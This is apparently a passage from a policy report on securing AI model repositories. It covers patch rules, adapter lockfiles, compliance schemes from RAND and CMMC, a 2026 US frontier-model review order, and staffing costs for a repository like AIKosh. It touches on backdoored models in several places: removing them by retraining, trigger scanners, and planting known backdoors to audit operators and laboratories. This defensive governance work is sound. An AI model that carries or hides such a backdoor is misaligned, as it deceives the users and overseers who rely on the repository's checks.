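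Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a patch that only reduces a security risk normally doesn't count as a substantial modification, so the manufacturer doesn't have to assess the whole product again. That makes sense for a patch that changes a few lines of code, but retraining a model to remove a backdoor can change billions of weights and introduce new problems anywhere in its behaviour. Even a security fix to a model should therefore go through every behavioural test.

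A five-year support period is of limited use for AI models, because a supplier may have no reliable fix to offer. Under the support clause proposed earlier, suppliers would therefore have to answer reports and help with tests, but would not have to provide patches.

Mistakes in assembling an AI system can also go unnoticed. A program with the wrong version of a library often crashes, whereas a model with the wrong tokenizer, chat template or adapter may keep producing plausible but worse answers. Software developers use a lockfile, which lists the exact versions of everything a program needs, and Cesarano and Monperrus want an equivalent for AI. A repository could begin with adapters, which work properly only with the base model they were trained on. Each adapter would include the hash of its base model, and the download tool would block any other combination.

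Providers can also change hosted models without telling anyone. In a test that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users had no version number to go back to. A public gateway should give every model a fixed version, announce replacements in advance and keep the old version available for a while unless it has a serious flaw.

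### Evidence that software rules reduce incidents

Neither side in the dispute over the American form gave evidence on whether it had reduced security incidents. Vought called the process "unproven" without citing any measurements, and the critics quoted in CyberScoop and Cybersecurity Dive gave no figures for attacks prevented. Schwartz said it was too early to tell whether the repeal would change the security of the software that agencies use.

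A convincing study would have been difficult. Agencies had the common form for only 22 months, from March 2024 to January 2026. The government buys much of the same software as everyone else, so there was no obvious comparison group. The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look for them, and a new reporting rule can make security appear worse.

There is better evidence that rules change what suppliers do than that they prevent attacks. Suppliers sign packages far more often on Maven Central, which requires signatures, than on registries that don't, but this difference doesn't show whether the signatures stopped any attacks.

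The Cyber Resilience Act may eventually provide better data. Every two years ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, must submit a report on security trends, based on the notifications it receives, to an EU body called the Cooperation Group. The first is due by September 2028. The law doesn't require ENISA to publish these reports, but the Commission must submit a public evaluation of the whole law by December 2030.

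A repository could learn about its standard's effects sooner by collecting figures before the standard takes effect. It could run the file scans on its existing catalogue, count the harmful files and unsigned models, and time how long its staff take to find every derivative of a given base model. Repeating this a year later would show whether the standard had improved the catalogue and the operator's response. A small repository would probably have too few attacks to measure the standard's effect on them.

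## Who checks compliance and what it costs

A standard has little effect unless somebody checks that suppliers follow it. For the university's model, the checker could be the university itself, the repository's operator, an independent company or a government agency. Each would see different evidence and have different powers.

### Four ways to check compliance

| | Supplier declares | Operator checks | Accredited third party assesses | Government body tests |
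|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | All its own records, including private data | The files, and whatever the supplier discloses | The files, plus confidential records if the contract allows | The files, plus anything the law lets it demand |
| Whom it can punish | Nobody | The supplier, by refusing or removing its models | The supplier, by withholding a certificate | Suppliers and operators in its jurisdiction |
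| How it fails | The supplier overlooks or hides a problem | The operator wants a bigger catalogue or lacks staff | Assessors are lenient to win business, or there are too few of them | Rules go out of date, or politics influences decisions |
| How the failure shows | An outside audit or an incident | Exceptions and dismissed alarms pile up | Pass rates differ between assessors, or queues and fees grow | Decisions come late or without published reasons |

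A supplier's declaration of compliance costs little, but a supplier that has missed a problem will sign as confidently as one that has none, so the problem can stay hidden for years. A shortage of assessors, by contrast, is obvious to every supplier waiting for an assessment.

### What RAND found in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares how American security rules have worked for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the electricity grid, payment cards, cloud services and government contractors. It also draws on a literature review and interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

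They concluded that a compliance scheme needs four elements, and their cases show what happens when one is weak:

- **Leadership and capacity.** The health privacy rules known as HIPAA cover more than a million organisations, but at one point the responsible office had only 60 investigators.
- **Security requirements.** The Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites, and some sites found the guidance irrelevant.
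- **Verification.** The health regulator relied mainly on self-assessment at first. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.
- **Enforcement.** Some electricity companies didn't fully follow the industry's voluntary standards. In 2005 Congress allowed the industry body to penalise them.

Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to tell which schemes produced the best security, so their findings are better evidence about what makes organisations comply than about what stops attacks.

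They then sketched three schemes for developers of advanced AI:

- **SAFE-AI** would be a law. A government institute would set mandatory rules, inspect developers and fine them from $100,000 to more than $10 million.
- **SecureAI Authorization** would be a condition of federal use. Third-party assessors would audit developers, and a developer that fell short could lose its authorisation.
- **The Frontier AI Security Standards Organization** would be an industry consortium that certifies its members and can withdraw the certificate.

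Mitch and colleagues expect both security and the burden on industry to be greatest under SAFE-AI and least under the consortium. They designed SecureAI Authorization to supplement M-22-18, but that is one of the software memoranda the White House withdrew in January 2026.

SAFE-AI would sort developers into tiers by the number of operations used in training, which works badly for derivative models. The university's fine-tuning took about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, far below the 10²³ at which yearly audits would begin, so the university could certify itself if only fine-tuning counted. But if the foreign developer trained the base model on 10 trillion tokens, that training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and the sketch does not specify whether those would count towards the university's total.

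### Lessons for repositories with many small suppliers

SecureAI Authorization is the closest match for a repository, because the repository's operator also offers a benefit that it can withdraw. Large fines make less sense for a university group that gives its model away.

RAND's cases also support precise rules over flexible ones. Detailed, uniform requirements worked well for payment cards because the companies handled similar data in similar ways, and model files are at least as uniform. Flexible rules require each organisation to assess its own risks, which small health care providers struggled to do. The health regulator now offers them templates and interactive tools, and a repository could do the same.

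Other parts of the RAND schemes don't suit a repository. Mitch and colleagues suggest that close, tailored oversight would be possible because there are few frontier developers. A repository can't inspect the offices of a hundred small suppliers, and it has little reason to, since it can inspect their files.

The federal cloud programme, FedRAMP, was slow to authorise new providers, so some agencies used uncertified services instead. Similarly, a researcher who has to wait three months for a national repository to approve a model will probably download it from Hugging Face instead, without the repository's checks.

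### The American scheme for defence contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how hard it is to move from self-attestation to independent assessment. The Pentagon originally let contractors attest to their own compliance. According to Mitch and colleagues, 2019 audits of a sample of contractors found some that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The Pentagon then decided that many contractors would need an independent assessment.

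The Pentagon's CMMC scheme didn't have enough assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that there were only around 100 assessment organisations, while experts thought the scheme needed thousands to shorten waits and lower fees. If each organisation completed one assessment a week, they would need nearly four years to assess 20,000 contractors.

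Independent assessments were due to become compulsory for many contractors on 10 November 2026, but the July suspension put them on hold. Alspach (2026) reports in *CMMC* that officials also began a 60-day review of the scheme's cost and complexity.

There is reason to doubt the self-assessments that remain. In *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, Poireault (2026) reported in August that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. In *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, Kovacs (2026) describes a similar pattern in two industry surveys. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind the surveys, benefit from such findings because they sell compliance products and services, but the 2019 audits support the same conclusion.

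In October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the scheme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

A repository's operators should therefore count the available assessors before they make assessment compulsory. They can start with the few models that most need independent testing and add more as laboratories gain capacity.

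### The review of frontier models

The United States is also trying government testing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. Section 3 works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations.
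2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose the partners that get early access.

The order states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing.

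The White House finalised the framework for these reviews in August but hasn't published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

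The framework currently exempts open-weight models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption, but sources told Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the administration might include open models later. It could do so without a new order, because the order's text doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

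The exemption spares small developers a burden, but it is hard to justify on security grounds for the most capable models, because nobody can recall open weights once they are released. The university's 8-billion-parameter model would be very unlikely to qualify as a frontier model in any case. A national repository therefore can't rely on this review for any of its admission checks.

Critics disagree about whether the review is too weak or too strong. Just Security objects that a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that doesn't want to take part. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that participation is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release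 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Both criticisms can be right. The order gives the government no power to compel a review, but the government has other powers that developers fear. This is a bad combination for a standard, because developers can't tell what they must do or appeal a rule they haven't seen.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness: the NSA director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money.

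The administration has since taken a small step towards outside assessment. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that it announced another executive order and an accord with industry on 29 September. The accord isn't binding, but on 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that one goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

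### A division of the work

A repository can combine the four arrangements so that each makes up for another's weakness. The supplier signs a declaration about facts only it knows, such as what data it used. The operator checks every submission. An accredited laboratory tests models in the higher tier, and the operator chooses and pays the laboratory so that suppliers can't choose a lenient one.

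A government body outside the operator's management audits the operator once a year. It submits a few models with known defects, including a planted backdoor, and publishes how many the operator caught. It also hears appeals from suppliers.

### A year's work for a repository the size of AIKosh

The estimate below uses AIKosh's 329 models and its growth of about ten models a month. The other figures are assumptions, and an operator should replace them with figures from its own records after a few months.

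- Suppliers submit 120 new models and 60 new versions a year, or 180 submissions.
- Software checks all of them, and a reviewer spends four hours on each one's results, template and bill of materials.
- In 30% of cases, an alarm or a missing document takes another 16 hours to resolve.
- The higher tier contains 5% of submissions, and a laboratory spends 300 hours on each.
- Suppliers use 30 new base models a year, which take 20 hours each to test.
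- A full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year.

| Work | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review | 180 | 4 | 720 |
| Extra review | 54 | 16 | 864 |
| Deep testing | 9 | 300 | 2,700 |
| New base models | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Yearly retest of the catalogue | 329 | 1 | 329 |
| Flaw reports, revocation list and help for suppliers | 2 employees | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| **Total** | | | **8,413** |

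This work would take slightly more than five people. At $60 an hour for the operator's staff and $150 an hour for the laboratory, it would cost about $748,000.

Computing adds much less. If each submission and each yearly retest takes 20 hours on one data-centre chip, each base model takes 100 and each deep test takes 1,000, the total is 22,180 hours a year, or about $67,000 at $3 an hour. This brings the yearly cost to about $814,000, not counting storage and downloads.

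The first year would take more work, because the operator would also have to review the models it already has. At the same rates, admitting 329 models and testing 16 of them in depth would take about 7,700 additional hours.

At 90 rupees to the dollar, $814,000 is about ₹7.3 crore. The IndiaAI programme's entire "Safe & Trusted AI" budget of ₹20.46 crore would fund less than three years of this work. Indian salaries may well be lower than these rates, but the work would still need its own funding. The cost would be a small part of the programme's full budget of more than ₹10,000 crore.

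### How the tier boundary changes the cost

Each deep test costs about $48,000, and everything else costs about $382,000 a year. If *N* submissions enter the higher tier, the yearly cost is therefore roughly

$382,000 + $48,000 × *N*.

The shares in this table are also assumptions:

| Models that get deep testing | Submissions | Full-time people | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.6 | $0.4 million |
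| Those for high-stakes uses or with dangerous capabilities (5%) | 9 | 5.3 | $0.8 million |
| Those, plus every derivative of a Chinese base model (40%) | 72 | 17.1 | $3.8 million |
| All | 180 | 37.3 | $9.0 million |

The choice of boundary affects cost far more than the efficiency of routine checks does. A clause about country of origin could add $3 million, while doubling the share of submissions that need extra review would add only about $52,000.

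An operator that wants such a clause can reduce testing time by having each base model tested in depth only once. Suppose the 72 submissions derive from eight base models. If the laboratory spends 300 hours on each base model and 40 on each submission, the total falls from 21,600 hours to 5,280. The shorter test can concentrate on what the supplier changed.

The university's submission needed extra review on top of the routine review because its first version contained pickle files, a vague bill of materials and a phrase that set off the trigger scanner. Together, the reviews come to 20 hours of staff time, or about $1,260 including computing. If the university had offered the model for medical use, the cost would have risen to more than $49,000.

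Such a jump gives suppliers a reason to describe every model as a general assistant, especially if a deep test delays publication by months. The operator should therefore compare the declared use with the model card and training data, and place a model in the higher tier if, for example, it was declared as general but trained on 60,000 hospital records.

### Recognising another country's tests

Two countries that distribute the same model could accept each other's results instead of testing it twice. Suppose three repositories each test nine models in depth every year, and six of those models are common to all three. Sharing results would reduce the total from 27 tests to 15 and save about $576,000 a year.

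Governments already do something similar for ordinary security products. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement accept one another's certificates up to a set level of assurance.

The main danger is that suppliers will go to whichever country has the easiest test. Mitch and colleagues describe the same weak-link problem in the electricity grid, where one careless company can endanger the others. Members could guard against it by exchanging models with hidden backdoors to test their laboratories, and publishing each laboratory's detection rate. They should also keep the right to refuse a model and warn each other within 24 hours of withdrawing one.

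Recognition is easiest for evidence that the receiving country can check itself, such as hashes and file scans. The savings come from recognizing deep tests, so the test report has to list the exact files, methods and results, not just a pass.

The results of secret tests are very hard to recognise. A foreign operator can't judge a result from the classified American process if it doesn't know what the process measures or where the threshold is. Axios reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. Conner (2026) also asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with those governments.

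### Keeping the rules fair to small suppliers

Mitch and colleagues report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees see the defence requirements as a serious barrier to federal work. If a repository charged suppliers $48,000 for deep testing, the fee would be negligible for a large developer but might lead a university group to abandon its model.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that had read the American framework were the big ones, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Kristian Stout, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, approves of the order's decision not to require a licence for every model, but warns that the review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

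A repository should publish its requirements, methods and pass marks. It has good reason to keep the 3,000 test prompts private, because a supplier could train its model to pass them, but it should withhold them from large suppliers too.

Free testing also needs a limit, or one large company could fill the laboratory's schedule with tests of minor versions. The operator could pay for one deep test per supplier each year and charge for any more. It could also promise a decision on standard-tier models within 30 working days. Publishing waiting times and rejection rates by size of supplier would give small suppliers evidence if they were waiting longer than large ones.
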